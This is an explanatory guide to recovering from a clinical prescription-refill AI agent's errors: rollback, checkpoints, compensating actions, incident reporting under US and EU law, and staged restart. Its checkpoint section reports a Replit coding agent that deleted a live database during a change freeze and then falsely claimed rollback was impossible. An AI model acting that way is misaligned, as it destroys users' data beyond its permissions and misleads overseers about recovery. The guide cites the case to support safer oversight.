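Restoring earlier permissions can undo a safety restriction. If the medical group took blood thinners off the agent's list on Wednesday because of an error, restoring Monday's permissions would put them back on it. The group should compare the old and new permissions and keep the stricter setting for each drug.

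A partial rollback made things worse in August 2012 at the trading firm Knight Capital, which had installed new code on seven of its eight servers. The new code reused a flag, a marker attached to certain orders, that also activated an old function called Power Peg. *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure* quotes the regulator's finding that the seven updated servers worked correctly, while the eighth still had defective Power Peg code and sent a continuous stream of orders.

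Knight's engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. This restored the old code, which contained the defect, while orders with the new flag kept arriving. SiliconANGLE (2013) reports that further orders then activated Power Peg, and that the losses built up within 45 minutes. The SEC, which regulates US securities markets, put the losses at more than $460 million.

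Lonkar recommends having a tested procedure for version rollback and a recovery package containing the earlier configuration, the matching tool versions, the routing settings and any steps needed to convert the agent's memory back. Lonkar hasn't tried the framework on a real agent, but the medical group could test its own package by restoring last month's version in a copy of the system and running a few hundred old requests through it.

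### When the old version is gone or has the same defect

Many agents use a model that a vendor hosts, and vendors retire old models. If the medical group updated its agent because the vendor was withdrawing the previous model, the group may have no earlier version to restore. Engineers could run the new model with the old instructions and tools, but that combination would be a new version that needs testing.

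The owners can help make a later rollback possible by specifying a fixed, dated version of the model instead of a name that always points to the latest one. They should record when the vendor will retire that version and test a replacement before then. A model that the owners run on their own computers is a safer fallback because no vendor can withdraw it. If no tested version is available, the agent has to stay paused or work under tight restrictions.

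The earlier version may have the same defect, so before restoring it, engineers can run the failed requests through it in a test copy. They should run each request several times because the answers may vary. If the earlier version also fails, the update probably wasn't the cause, and the fault may lie elsewhere, such as in a change to the pharmacy's data. Even if it handles 40 of 40 such requests correctly, its true failure rate on them could be as high as about 7%.

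The old version may also lack a fix that the update contained. If last month's version missed allergies that clinicians had typed as free text, restoring it would bring that fault back. The owners would then have to run one of two faulty versions or leave the agent off.

### Checkpoints and the Replit database

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a system's state that can be restored later. In July 2025, restoring a checkpoint reversed the damage after a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database. Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was testing the agent during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. According to Fortune (2025), the agent wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

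The agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes his later post saying that the rollback worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already said rollbacks covered database changes. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, a Replit spokesperson says that the agent hallucinated the answer and that the company has since made it search the documentation.

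If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have missed the chance to recover his data. According to Replit's *Data recovery* page, customers can restore a live database to a point within the past 7 or 28 days, depending on their plan. Owners therefore need written restore instructions that staff have practised and can follow without asking the agent.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for restoring something exactly:

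- Someone recorded the earlier state in full.
- Whoever is undoing the action can write that state back without anyone else's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Lemkin's database seems to have met all three. A prescription that has reached a patient doesn't meet the third.

Restoring a checkpoint can also destroy legitimate work done since. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a text file, added a later edit by someone else, and tried to undo only the agent's change. Restoring the whole saved file erased the later edit in all eight cases. A method that removes only the agent's edit preserved the later work in the four cases where the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When both edits were on the same line, it left the file unchanged so that a person could decide.

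If staff restored Monday's copy of a patient's record on Thursday, they would remove the refill agent's wrong notes, but they would also delete an allergy that a nurse had recorded on Wednesday. Staff should correct the agent's entries individually.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Safe to Resume?* that restoring a checkpoint can leave an agent's internal state inconsistent with the outside world. Software should therefore compare the restored refill agent's record of sent renewals with the pharmacy's before the agent acts again.

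### Compensating actions in reverse order

When nobody can restore the earlier state, staff or software must offset the agent's actions. *Revisable by Design* links this approach to the saga, a database method from 1987. A saga divides a long job into small steps and pairs each with a compensating action. If a step fails, the software runs the compensating actions for the completed steps, starting with the most recent.

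*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method for agents. The software logs each tool call and its result. If a call fails, the software retries it, then looks for another tool, and finally works backwards through the log, undoing earlier calls. To undo a flight booking, for example, it cancels the flight using the confirmation number from the original booking. The refill agent's log would likewise need to include the pharmacy's reference number for each renewal.

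Undoing actions in reverse order matters when a later action depends on an earlier one. Suppose the refill agent sends a 90-day renewal and then records the earliest date the patient may request more. If staff cancel the renewal but leave the date, the agent may reject the patient's next request as too early. In reverse order, staff would remove the date and then cancel the renewal. But if the patient is already on the way to collect the wrong tablets, staff should call the pharmacy before correcting anything else.

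Automatic compensation isn't yet reliable enough to leave unsupervised in a clinic. In one of Perera and colleagues' tests, an agent tried to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so the agent had to cancel the first two. It succeeded in two of three runs with their software and in none without it. With a stronger reasoning model, it failed all three runs even with the software. Three runs are too few to estimate a success rate, but the stronger model didn't solve the problem.

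Their software also treats a tool as having no side effects if it can't find a compensating action for it. That would be dangerous for a clinical agent, because the actions that nobody can offset are often the most important. Waghmare and Sufi's software has a safer default, which is to treat any action it doesn't recognise as irreversible.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory over long periods, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. It recommends linking each outside effect of an agent's actions to the records that justified it. If a pharmacy file turned out to be wrong, the medical group could then find every renewal that relied on it, which would also help it find affected patients later.

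### Classifying tools before launch

Owners can decide in advance which actions staff will be able to undo. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate ordinary computer programs, sorts actions into three classes. Clearing a draft is reversible, sending a mistaken notification is compensable because the agent can send a correction, and completing a financial settlement is irreversible. The design's rollback screen marks the effects that the software can't offset automatically.

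Waghmare and Sufi use five classes and suggest how much freedom an agent should have in each. The last column applies these classes to the refill agent.

| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested rule | Refill agent's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing, because nothing outside changed | Act alone | Read a medication list |
| Restorable | Writing back a saved state that nobody outside has seen change | Act, then notify someone | Place a renewal in the outgoing queue |
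| Compensable | A known further action with a limited cost | Ask first, or stay within an approved budget | Send a renewal that software can cancel |
| Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask each time | Send a renewal that staff can cancel only by phone |
| Irreversible | Nothing would work | Never act alone | Advise a patient to skip a dose |

The same tool can belong in different classes depending on how the agent uses it, as with the two kinds of renewal. An action's class can also change over time, because staff cannot cancel a renewal once the patient has the tablets. Owners should therefore record each action's class and how long the action stays reversible.

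People can also disagree about a tool's class. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 tools with AI assistance. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 148 ratings, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Of these, 75 matched the draft, 67 were stricter and six were more lenient. Although the review wasn't an independent check of the drafts, it suggests that the medical group should have two people classify each tool separately and use the stricter answer until they agree.

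Reversibility is also different from severity. Waghmare and Sufi treat deliberately sending information to an outsider as irreversible, since deleting a message doesn't make the recipient forget it. Under their suggested rule, the refill agent would need approval even to ask a patient how many tablets are left. Advising a patient to skip a dose is just as irreversible but far more dangerous. They say that their reversibility classes don't replace a judgement of severity, so owners need to consider both reversibility and severity when deciding which actions require approval.

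### Forty wrong prescriptions

Suppose an update installed on Monday makes the refill agent read "half a tablet" as "one tablet". By Thursday, when a pharmacist notices, it has doubled the dose in 40 prescriptions. The medical group pauses the agent and engineers reinstall the previous version, but the 40 prescriptions still have the wrong dose.

The pharmacy hasn't received 25 of the renewals, because these patients asked for refills early and the outgoing queue holds each renewal until a week before the patient's current supply runs out. Staff can delete these 25 and prepare correct ones. This is a rollback in the software sense, because the group has the original doses and controls the queue, and nobody outside it has seen the mistake.

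If engineers reinstall the old version but forget to correct the queue, the queue will keep sending orders for double doses to the pharmacy for days. If they replace the whole queue with Monday's backup, they will also delete the correct renewals added since Monday.

The pharmacy has dispensed another ten, but those patients are still finishing their old packets. The compensating actions are to phone each patient, explain that the dose is still half a tablet, and arrange a corrected prescription and label. If seven in ten calls get an answer, three patients will still be unreached after the first round and about one after the second. Staff should start with the patients whose old packets will run out soonest, and have another way to reach anyone who doesn't answer.

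The other five patients have already started taking the double dose. Correcting the prescription prevents further overdoses but doesn't remove the drug from their bodies. A clinician needs to contact each of them the same day, ask about symptoms, order any necessary tests and decide what they should take next. One patient may need to skip a dose, while another can go straight back to half a tablet, so software shouldn't make that choice. The patients may recover fully, even though nobody can reverse what the agent did.

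### Why irreversible actions need stricter limits

The owners' limit for pausing the agent was a 20% chance that it had deteriorated. Suppose that figure assumes every serious error reaches the patient. If staff could stop 25 of every 40 serious errors in the queue, the average harm per error would fall to 37.5% of the original estimate. Using the earlier formula, the limit would become:

**0.0004 ÷ (0.002 × 0.375) ≈ 53%**

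The limit would stay at 20% for errors that staff can't reverse. If those errors were also three times as harmful as average, the limit would fall to about 7%. The higher limit for reversible errors is safe only if staff find the fault while the renewals are still in the queue, so slow review would lower that limit.

Even a very low limit can't prevent the first error, because the statistics can detect a change only after errors occur. If a single mistake could kill or permanently injure a patient, a clinician should approve the action beforehand. Lonkar similarly recommends identifying irreversible effects before an update goes live and applying stricter controls to them. Approving the refill agent's 60 weekly blood-thinner requests would take four hours a week, at four minutes each.

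The owners can also keep actions reversible for longer. IT Brew describes a cleaning company's agent whose new records go into a temporary buffer, where an employee can undo a mistake before it overwrites a good record. The refill agent's outgoing queue similarly holds prescriptions for patients who ask early, and the delay doesn't harm them because they still have tablets. Without the queue, all 40 wrong prescriptions would have gone to the pharmacy.

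## Investigating and reporting a clinical incident

Reinstalling an old version of the agent can destroy the evidence of what went wrong with the new one. In the case of the 40 doubled doses, engineers who overwrote the faulty version on Thursday might never learn why it read "half a tablet" as "one tablet". Pausing the agent leaves it unchanged, so the medical group should pause it, copy it and its records, and only then restore the earlier version. Copying should not delay calls to patients who are taking a double dose.

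### Preserving the evidence

The copy needs to include the logs from the agent and the execution gate, the record system's log of who connected to it, the agent's saved memory, and the version of every part that engineers might restore. It should also include the patients' records as they stood when the agent acted, because staff will soon correct them, and an investigator who sees only the corrected records may think the agent ignored information that wasn't there at the time.

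Other companies may hold some of the evidence. If the vendor that hosts the model deletes its logs after 30 days, the group has to ask for a copy at once and stop any routine deletion of its own. The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use a high-risk AI system to keep the logs they control for at least six months (European Commission, *Article 26*). Some injuries from a wrong prescription, such as slow kidney damage, could take longer than that to appear.

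The AI Act also limits how a provider, the organisation that supplies an AI system, may investigate an incident it has reported. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later assessment of the causes. The rule concerns investigations, so it probably doesn't forbid an urgent rollback to protect patients, but making a complete copy of the system first avoids a dispute over whether the rollback was allowed.

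### Grading severity and finding every patient

Each case needs one grade for actual harm and another for potential harm. A patient who took a double dose for two days and feels well has suffered no harm, but the same mistake with a different drug might have killed them. If the group graded only actual harm, it would give its most useful near misses the lowest priority.

To find other affected patients, staff first define what to look for, such as every renewal by the faulty version where the original instructions included half a tablet. Suppose the agent handled 860 requests between Monday and Thursday, and this search finds 40 wrong doses among them. The definition may still be too narrow, because the agent might also have misread "one and a half tablets" or "every other day".

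Staff can test the definition by checking a random sample of the other 820 requests. If they check 100 and find no errors, there could still be about 22 wrong prescriptions among the 720 unchecked requests. Checking all 820 at four minutes each would take 55 hours, which may be worth it when the errors are dangerous. A quicker option is to check every request for a high-risk drug and sample the rest.

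### Telling patients and establishing causes

The clinician who phones a patient about a wrong dose should tell them that the error came from software, what the group knows so far and when to expect an update. Waiting for the full investigation would leave patients unable to connect a new symptom with the error. A second conversation can cover the cause once the group has established it.

A finding that "the model made a mistake" is too shallow to prevent the next incident. An investigation of the doubled doses might find several causes, each needing a different fix.

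- The update changed how the agent reads fractions.
- The tests before launch included no half-tablet prescriptions.
- Pharmacists were reviewing only one renewal in five, so the fault went unnoticed until Thursday.
- The gate checked whether a drug was on the list but didn't compare the new dose with the old one.

The last of these may matter most, because simply comparing doses would have blocked all 40 errors whatever the model did. The agent's own explanation is weak evidence, as the Replit agent's false claim about its database showed. Investigators should instead rerun the failed requests in a copy of the system, changing one part at a time.

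Someone who didn't build or choose the agent should lead this work. Joyce and colleagues recommend that a health system keep the team that oversees an AI tool separate from the team that runs it, with no shared members if possible. The refill agent's owners could divide the work like this.

| Step | Who leads | When |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve logs and versions | Model owner, with a copy held by another department | Before any rollback |
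| Grade severity | Clinical reviewer | The same day, then again as facts arrive |
| Find affected patients | Chief pharmacist, with a data analyst | First list within 24 hours |
| Disclose | Each patient's own clinician | The same day for anyone who took a wrong dose |
| Inform the vendor | Model owner | Within 24 hours |
| Establish causes | Patient-safety lead | First account within two weeks |
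| Inform regulators | Compliance manager | By the legal deadline, even if the cause is unknown |
| Warn other sites | Medical director | As soon as a part they share looks faulty |

### Connecting technical alarms with patient-safety reports

Hospitals have systems for reporting patient injuries and near misses, and engineers have separate systems for software faults. If the two aren't connected, engineers may fix a fault and close their ticket before anyone checks whether it hurt patients. When the refill agent's CUSUM score passes 4.5, the monitor should pause the agent and file a patient-safety report. The report should list the errors that raised the score, so that a clinician can review the patients involved first.

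Information in safety reports also has to reach engineers. Joyce and colleagues describe how Duke Health, an academic health system in North Carolina, does this through its ordinary reporting system.

1. A member of staff reports an event and uses the AI flag to mark that an AI tool may have been involved.
2. An AI clinical reviewer and a central monitor from the AI governance team join the hospital's usual safety review.
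3. They work with the tool's clinical owner and model owner, whom Duke has made accountable for it in advance, to find the root cause and decide what to change.
4. The clinical reviewer records the event, its severity, its cause, the remedy and the potential for harm, including in cases where staff prevented the harm.
5. The clinical and model owners carry out the remedy.
6. Staff escalate high-severity events to the leaders of AI governance as needed.

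A separate repository collects concerns other than safety events, such as a tool being awkward to use or unfair to some patients. Dashboards show the number and severity of events for each tool and location, adjusted for volume, so that leaders can spot recurring problems.

The main strength of this process is that staff don't have to learn a second reporting system. Joyce and colleagues give no figures on how many events it has caught or how quickly, and one of them works in the Duke programme, so their account is best read as a description of the design, not as evidence that it works. They say escalation should be timely but don't set a limit in hours, which an organisation copying the process should add.

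The process also depends on the reporter knowing that AI played a part, and not knowing this is a common reason events go unreported. The refill agent's owners could have software compare every new safety report with the agent's log and add the flag if the agent renewed a drug for that patient in the past 30 days. In a group with 60,000 patients and 50 safety reports a month, chance would produce at most about seven matches if each report concerned a random patient. The real number would probably be higher, because people who take more drugs also have more medical problems, but a reviewer could check the matches in an afternoon.

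If a flagged report describes a stop event, the clinical reviewer pauses the agent at once. Otherwise, the reviewer decides whether it was a serious error and enters it in the CUSUM under the date the agent acted.

### Which agents count as medical devices

Whether the organisation must report the incident externally depends largely on whether the agent is a medical device. Joyce and colleagues explain that in the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI that qualifies as a device, including some clinical decision support software. Many administrative and documentation tools fall outside the FDA's authority, and some fall outside federal regulation altogether. An agent that books appointments or drafts notes would usually be outside the FDA's authority, although a wrong note can injure a patient.

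The refill agent is harder to classify because it decides whether a patient continues treatment. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in Utah's pilots, but that doesn't settle whether such agents are medical devices. Joyce and colleagues also want policymakers to clarify how the rules apply to tools health systems build for themselves.

In the EU, the manufacturer's intended purpose largely determines whether software is a medical device. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is usually in Class IIa or higher. The class also affects whether the AI Act treats the agent as high-risk. According to guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group, a body of national regulators, AI devices in Classes IIa, IIb and III are high-risk, while most Class I devices and devices that a hospital makes for its own use under a special exemption are not (MDCG, 2025).

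An agent that isn't a device can still be high-risk if the AI Act lists its use in Annex III, as it does for the triage of emergency patients. Software can also be high-risk as a "safety component" of a regulated product. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, narrowed this route by excluding software used only for purposes such as convenience, automation or efficient service. A scheduling agent therefore wouldn't become high-risk just because it runs inside a medical product.

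### US reporting duties

For agents that are devices, the main US reporting rules are in 21 CFR Part 803. The FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* page summarises the duties of hospitals and manufacturers.

| Who reports | What triggers the report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital or other user facility | A death that the device may have caused or contributed to | FDA and manufacturer | 10 work days |
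| Hospital or other user facility | A serious injury of the same kind | Manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 work days |
| Manufacturer | A death, a serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause one if it happened again | FDA | 30 calendar days |
| Manufacturer | An event that needs action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or one that the FDA has designated | FDA | 5 work days |

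User facilities also send the FDA a yearly summary by 1 January. The definitions in the FDA's *Medical Device Reporting* (2021) determine how these duties would apply to an agent. A serious injury is one that threatens life, causes permanent damage, or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage. The refill agent's "serious error" is a much wider category because it includes mistakes that could have seriously harmed a patient but didn't.

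A device counts as having contributed if it may have been a factor, even through poor design or user error, so a hospital can't leave an injury unreported because a clinician approved the agent's mistake. It also can't wait for its investigation to finish. The hospital becomes aware of an event when any of its medical personnel, including staff who handle medical complaints, has information that reasonably suggests a reportable event. The 10 work days start the next day, according to FindLaw's copy of the rule, current to January 2025. If a nurse hears about the injury on Friday and the AI governance committee hears ten days later, most of the reporting period has passed.

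The refill agent's owners may have no duty to report, because the definition of a user facility excludes physicians' offices and the FDA counts a group practice as a physician's office. A medical group that runs 2,000 renewals a week could have no duties as a user facility under Part 803 even if its agent were a device and caused a death, while a hospital running the same agent would have to report the death.

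Near misses can also go unreported, because hospitals can report malfunctions that injured nobody but don't have to. The manufacturer must report a malfunction if a repeat would be likely to cause death or serious injury, but it can't report one it doesn't know about. The FDA may therefore learn of a fault because a hospital told the manufacturer about a dangerous near miss.

### European reporting duties

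The EU's device rules put the reporting duty on manufacturers. Article 87 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), as adopted, requires a report as soon as a causal link with a serious incident is established or reasonably possible. The outer limits run from the day the manufacturer becomes aware:

- 15 days for most serious incidents
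- 10 days for a death or an unanticipated serious deterioration in someone's health
- 2 days for a serious threat to public health

A manufacturer that isn't sure whether it has to report must report anyway, and it may send an incomplete report first. It must also tell the authorities about any field safety corrective action, and must do so before taking the action unless the matter is urgent. A field safety corrective action is a step, such as a recall, that reduces the risk from devices already in use. A vendor that withdrew a dangerous version of an agent from every hospital would probably be taking one.

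The EU rules cover near misses more directly than the American ones do. MDCG (2023) explains that whether an incident is serious depends on its actual or potential effect on health. If a pharmacist catches a doubled dose of a blood thinner before the patient takes it, the manufacturer may still have to report the error.

Hospitals have no general duty to report incidents under Article 87. Governments need only encourage professionals and patients to report them. When an authority receives such a report, it informs the manufacturer, which must then either file its own report or explain why the incident isn't serious.

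In December 2025, the European Commission proposed giving manufacturers 30 days instead of 15 to report less critical serious incidents, according to Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025). An agent as busy as the refill agent could then handle about 4,300 more requests before a regulator heard about the problem.

The AI Act gives hospitals duties of their own as deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use a high-risk system. Under Article 26, a hospital that has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor, as well as the authorities, without undue delay. This is the only one of these duties that requires a hospital to stop an agent, and it applies before anyone has proved an injury. The text makes no exception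 for cases where suspension would harm patients, so the hospital needs a substitute workflow ready before it has to suspend the agent.

A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. "Immediately" means within 24 hours under the Commission's draft guidance, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

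Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days, or within 10 days if someone has died. The limit is two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. But if the agent is a medical device or a safety component of one, Article 73 covers only breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, and the provider reports injuries under the device rules. If such an agent gave a patient the wrong dose, its provider would report under Article 87 of those rules. If the agent refused refills to patients of one ethnic group, the provider might have to report under Article 73, and under both articles if the refusals also injured someone.

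The Omnibus postponed most of these AI Act duties because the technical standards weren't ready. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, deployers' duties start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products such as medical devices.

Sources differ on when Article 73 starts to apply. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026, while Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the two later dates. *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* on ai-act-law.eu helps to explain the difference. The Omnibus delayed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, but not the chapter that contains Article 73. Because Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, the later dates are the ones that matter in practice.

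The rules for device makers may change again before then. The Commission's December 2025 proposal would make the device rules the main framework for AI medical devices, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*.

### Why internal limits should be stricter than legal ones

Most legal reporting duties begin when a patient has been injured or nearly injured. They require an organisation to notify a regulator, but apart from the duty to suspend in Article 26, they don't require it to stop the agent. An organisation that waited for a reporting duty to apply before pausing or rolling back the agent would act far too late.

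Suppose a hospital runs an agent like the refill agent, the agent is a device, and one in 20 serious errors causes a serious injury. At the unacceptable rate of six serious errors a week, the first serious injury would come after an average of 20 errors, or a little over three weeks. If staff checked every request promptly, the CUSUM would signal after about nine errors. There would be a 63% chance (0.95⁹) that nobody had been seriously injured by then.

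The legal deadlines add to the delay. The hospital has 10 work days to tell the manufacturer, which then has 30 calendar days to tell the FDA, so the FDA could learn of the injury 44 days after the hospital did, even if both met their deadlines. If the agent kept running during that time, it would handle about 12,600 more requests and make 38 more serious errors, two of which would cause serious injuries.

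The hospital's own response should therefore begin several steps earlier than its legal duty.

| Event | Internal response | Hospital's duty in the US | Manufacturer's duty in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gate blocks a forbidden renewal | Hold the case and count the attempt | None | Usually none |
| A pharmacist catches a dangerous dose in time | Investigate, add it to the CUSUM and tell the vendor | None | Report if it could have led to death or serious harm |
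| A patient takes the dose but is unharmed | Tell the patient and look for others | None | The same |
| A patient is seriously injured | Pause, if the agent is still running, and preserve the evidence | Tell the manufacturer within 10 work days | Report within 10 or 15 days |
| A patient dies | The same | Tell the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 work days | Report within 10 days |

Accepting an error rate doesn't remove the duty to report. At the accepted rate of 104 serious errors a year, the same assumption gives about five serious injuries, and the hospital would have to report each one. Article 87 exempts only expected side-effects that the manufacturer has documented and quantified, which the manufacturer reports as trends. Sending the wrong prescription would be hard to classify as a side-effect.

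### Failures that fall outside the rules

A drug theft at Erlanger Baroness, a hospital in Chattanooga, Tennessee, shows how easily a software failure can stay hidden. HealthDay (2026) reports that the hospital used Sentri7, AI software from Wolters Kluwer that looks for missing drugs. A nurse anaesthetist began taking leftover fentanyl in March 2025 and was using it daily by June. At the end of June, colleagues noticed him slurring his words and struggling to stay awake.

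The hospital then audited four months of his records and found about five occasions when Sentri7 hadn't flagged missing drugs, along with other inconsistencies it should have flagged. The state nursing board wrote in its order that the software was in its "initial learning phase". A Wolters Kluwer executive, who wasn't discussing Erlanger specifically, said Sentri7 has no such phase because the company trains it on 9 to 12 months of past data. An outside specialist wondered whether staff had used it wrongly. The company said it remained confident in the software, and the hospital declined to comment.

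Nobody has published enough to establish the cause. US hospitals don't have to disclose that they use this kind of software or report its malfunctions, even in their mandatory reports of stolen drugs. The failure became public only because Tennessee routinely releases disciplinary orders against nurses. About 700 hospitals use the Sentri7 product line, which can include this software. If the fault was in the product, other hospitals may have it too and have no way of knowing.

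Earlier test results wouldn't have warned them. In a 2022 study, the software found all 22 nurses whom 10 hospitals already knew had stolen drugs, and found them sooner than people had. The lead author worked for the company that then owned the software. Even if the result is accurate, software that misses 13% of thefts could still find all 22. Sentri7 monitors drugs rather than acting on patients' care, so it isn't an agent in the sense used here. But a hospital could buy a refill agent and keep its failures private in much the same way.

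Public records are better for devices, because the FDA publishes recalls. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) reports 182 recalls of 60 AI devices, an average of three each. Serious enough faults in devices therefore do reach the public record. The count can't be used as a failure rate for clinical agents, because it leaves out every tool outside the FDA's authority and every fault a manufacturer never learned about.

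Voluntary guidance covers some of what the law leaves out. In 2025, CHAI and the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, published guidance on the responsible use of AI in healthcare. According to Joyce and colleagues, the guidance's description of a patient-safety event includes unsafe recommendations, declining performance and near misses. By that description, Erlanger's missed alerts and the refill agent's 25 wrong prescriptions that never left the queue would count as events, whether or not the software was a medical device.

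Many clinicians may not know such policies exist. Healthcare Dive cites a survey in which only 8% of doctors said their organisation's process for AI decisions was clear and they understood its policies. CHAI has since released playbooks on topics including setting up a governance committee, monitoring a model's performance and managing outside developers.

Organisations also need a way to warn one another. ECRI, a US non-profit that studies patient safety, has opened its reporting network to AI errors (Taylor, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*, August 2026). Medical groups can send it reports that the FDA doesn't require. Fear of lawsuits may still stop organisations from reporting errors, and Joyce and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider legal protection for those that share what went wrong.

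A warning has to be specific before another organisation can act on it. A hospital would learn very little from "An AI refill tool made dosing errors." If the medical group gave the product, version and dates, and explained that the agent misread half-tablet instructions, a hospital with the same version could search its own log the same day.

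## Deciding when the agent may restart

A paused agent makes no errors, so a week without errors after the Friday alarm doesn't show that engineers have fixed the fault. Restricting the agent can mislead owners in a similar way. If the medical group takes blood thinners off the agent's list, serious errors will fall because the agent no longer handles the riskiest requests, even if it misreads doses as often as before.

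Liu and Liu therefore require evidence that the conditions for delegating the work hold again, not just an improved indicator, before a person restores the agent's permissions. This reauthorization covers a stated scope and duration. The University of York guidance also tells owners to define the criteria and process for bringing a system back. These are easier to agree on before a pause, when nobody is waiting for the agent.

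### Conditions for reauthorization

After the 40 doubled doses, the medical group could require the following.

| Condition | What the approver needs to see |
|---|---|
| Cause found or bounded | Engineers can reproduce the error by changing one part of the agent, or at least know which requests it affects |
| Repair tested | The repaired agent handles the 40 failed requests and several hundred new variants correctly |
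| Obligations cleared | Staff have reached all 40 patients, and every unfinished task has an owner |
| Named approver | One person has signed the decision and recorded the reasons |
| Limited scope | The agent handles 200 requests a week, none of them for blood thinners |
| Expiry date | The permissions lapse after 90 days unless the approver renews them |

Passing the 40 failed requests is weak evidence that the repair works, because engineers used those requests to write it. Lonkar recommends testing a frozen version on fresh cases. If engineers see the results and adjust the repair, they need a new set of cases. A pharmacist could write variants such as "half a tablet every other day" and keep them from the engineers until the test. The group should also check that the repair hasn't made the agent worse at other tasks, such as spotting allergies.

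Before the agent restarts, staff should decide how to handle the requests that built up during the pause. If routine refills waited for five days, there would be about 1,300 in the queue. The agent could renew them all within hours, before pharmacists had reviewed more than a few, so staff should either clear the backlog themselves or release it to the agent gradually.

The scope of a restart can differ between drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from Doctronic's list while the pilot continued. For three drugs that reduce clotting, it proposed questions about bleeding and recent procedures before every refill, and any "yes" would send the request to a physician. The first refill would last only 30 days, and the patient would have to see a physician at about day 90. The medical group could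 use similar rules to return blood thinners to the refill agent's list.

Permissions with an expiry date end if nobody acts. Doctronic's original agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lasts 12 months, and changes to the company's proposal need written approval. If the company fails to meet its obligations and can't produce an adequate plan to fix the problem, the agreement becomes void.

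Liu and Liu distinguish a clinician's decision that delegation is safe from a patient's decision that it is acceptable, and say that neither replaces the other. A patient who took a double dose may not want the agent to handle their next refill. They need a way to refuse that doesn't depend on the agent, such as a phone number.

### Returning in stages

Even a well-tested repair may fail on real requests, so the agent should return in stages.

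1. Silent running: the agent drafts a renewal for every request, but the execution gate sends none of them. Clinicians handle the requests as they did during the pause, and pharmacists compare the two sets of decisions.
2. Small share with prior review: the agent handles 200 requests a week, and a clinician checks each renewal before it goes out.
3. Small share with later review: the agent sends renewals itself, and a pharmacist checks all of them within a day.
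4. Full volume with tighter limits: the agent handles all 2,000 requests, but a smaller rise in errors pauses it.

Hospitals already use silent running for new tools. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS evaluation in which radiologists and other clinicians couldn't see the AI's output. The results informed the software's settings and its safety documents.

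*High Time for Pathology AI* says silent running can assess accuracy on incoming cases, technical reliability and speed, but can't directly establish whether a tool reduces pathologists' workload. For the refill agent, it wouldn't show how patients answer the agent's questions, because the agent wouldn't send any. Silent running also has no standard method. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on AI in clinical use, found that silent evaluations vary widely and that there is little direct evidence on how organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models.

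Before a small live trial, which engineers call a canary release, Lonkar recommends fixing its size, stop conditions and permitted tools, and naming someone with authority to stop it. The agent must not change during the trial, or the results will describe a version that no longer exists. For agents that can alter records or trigger outside work, Lonkar suggests that silent running or approval before each action may be better than live use. The refill agent's second stage therefore keeps a clinician's check.

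The 200 weekly requests should be a random sample of those within the agent's permitted scope. If staff give it only simple requests, a good result won't show how it handles difficult ones.

Confidence bootstrapping, a method from research on self-driving cars, is a formal version of staged return. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes how Bishop and colleagues limit early exposure and use a cautious prediction of how long the software will run without failure. As safe operation accumulates, the prediction improves and can justify wider use.

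Utah's refill pilot also has stages. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy agreement, a physician reviews the first 250 patients' renewals before the renewals go to a pharmacy. Healthesystems reports that for the next 1,000 patients, physicians do the review after the renewals go to a pharmacy. Fortune (2026) instead describes the first stage as 250 renewals in each category of medication, which could mean many times more cases.

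For the final stage, the medical group could start the CUSUM score at 2.25, halfway to the alarm line, instead of at zero. The agent would then be paused after three serious errors, instead of five, within about 500 requests. If its error rate were still 0.3%, it would have a 19% chance of making at least three errors in its first 500 requests, but a 2% chance of making at least five. A sound agent would make at least three about 1.4% of the time, so the tighter limit would cause few needless pauses.

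### How many clean cases are enough

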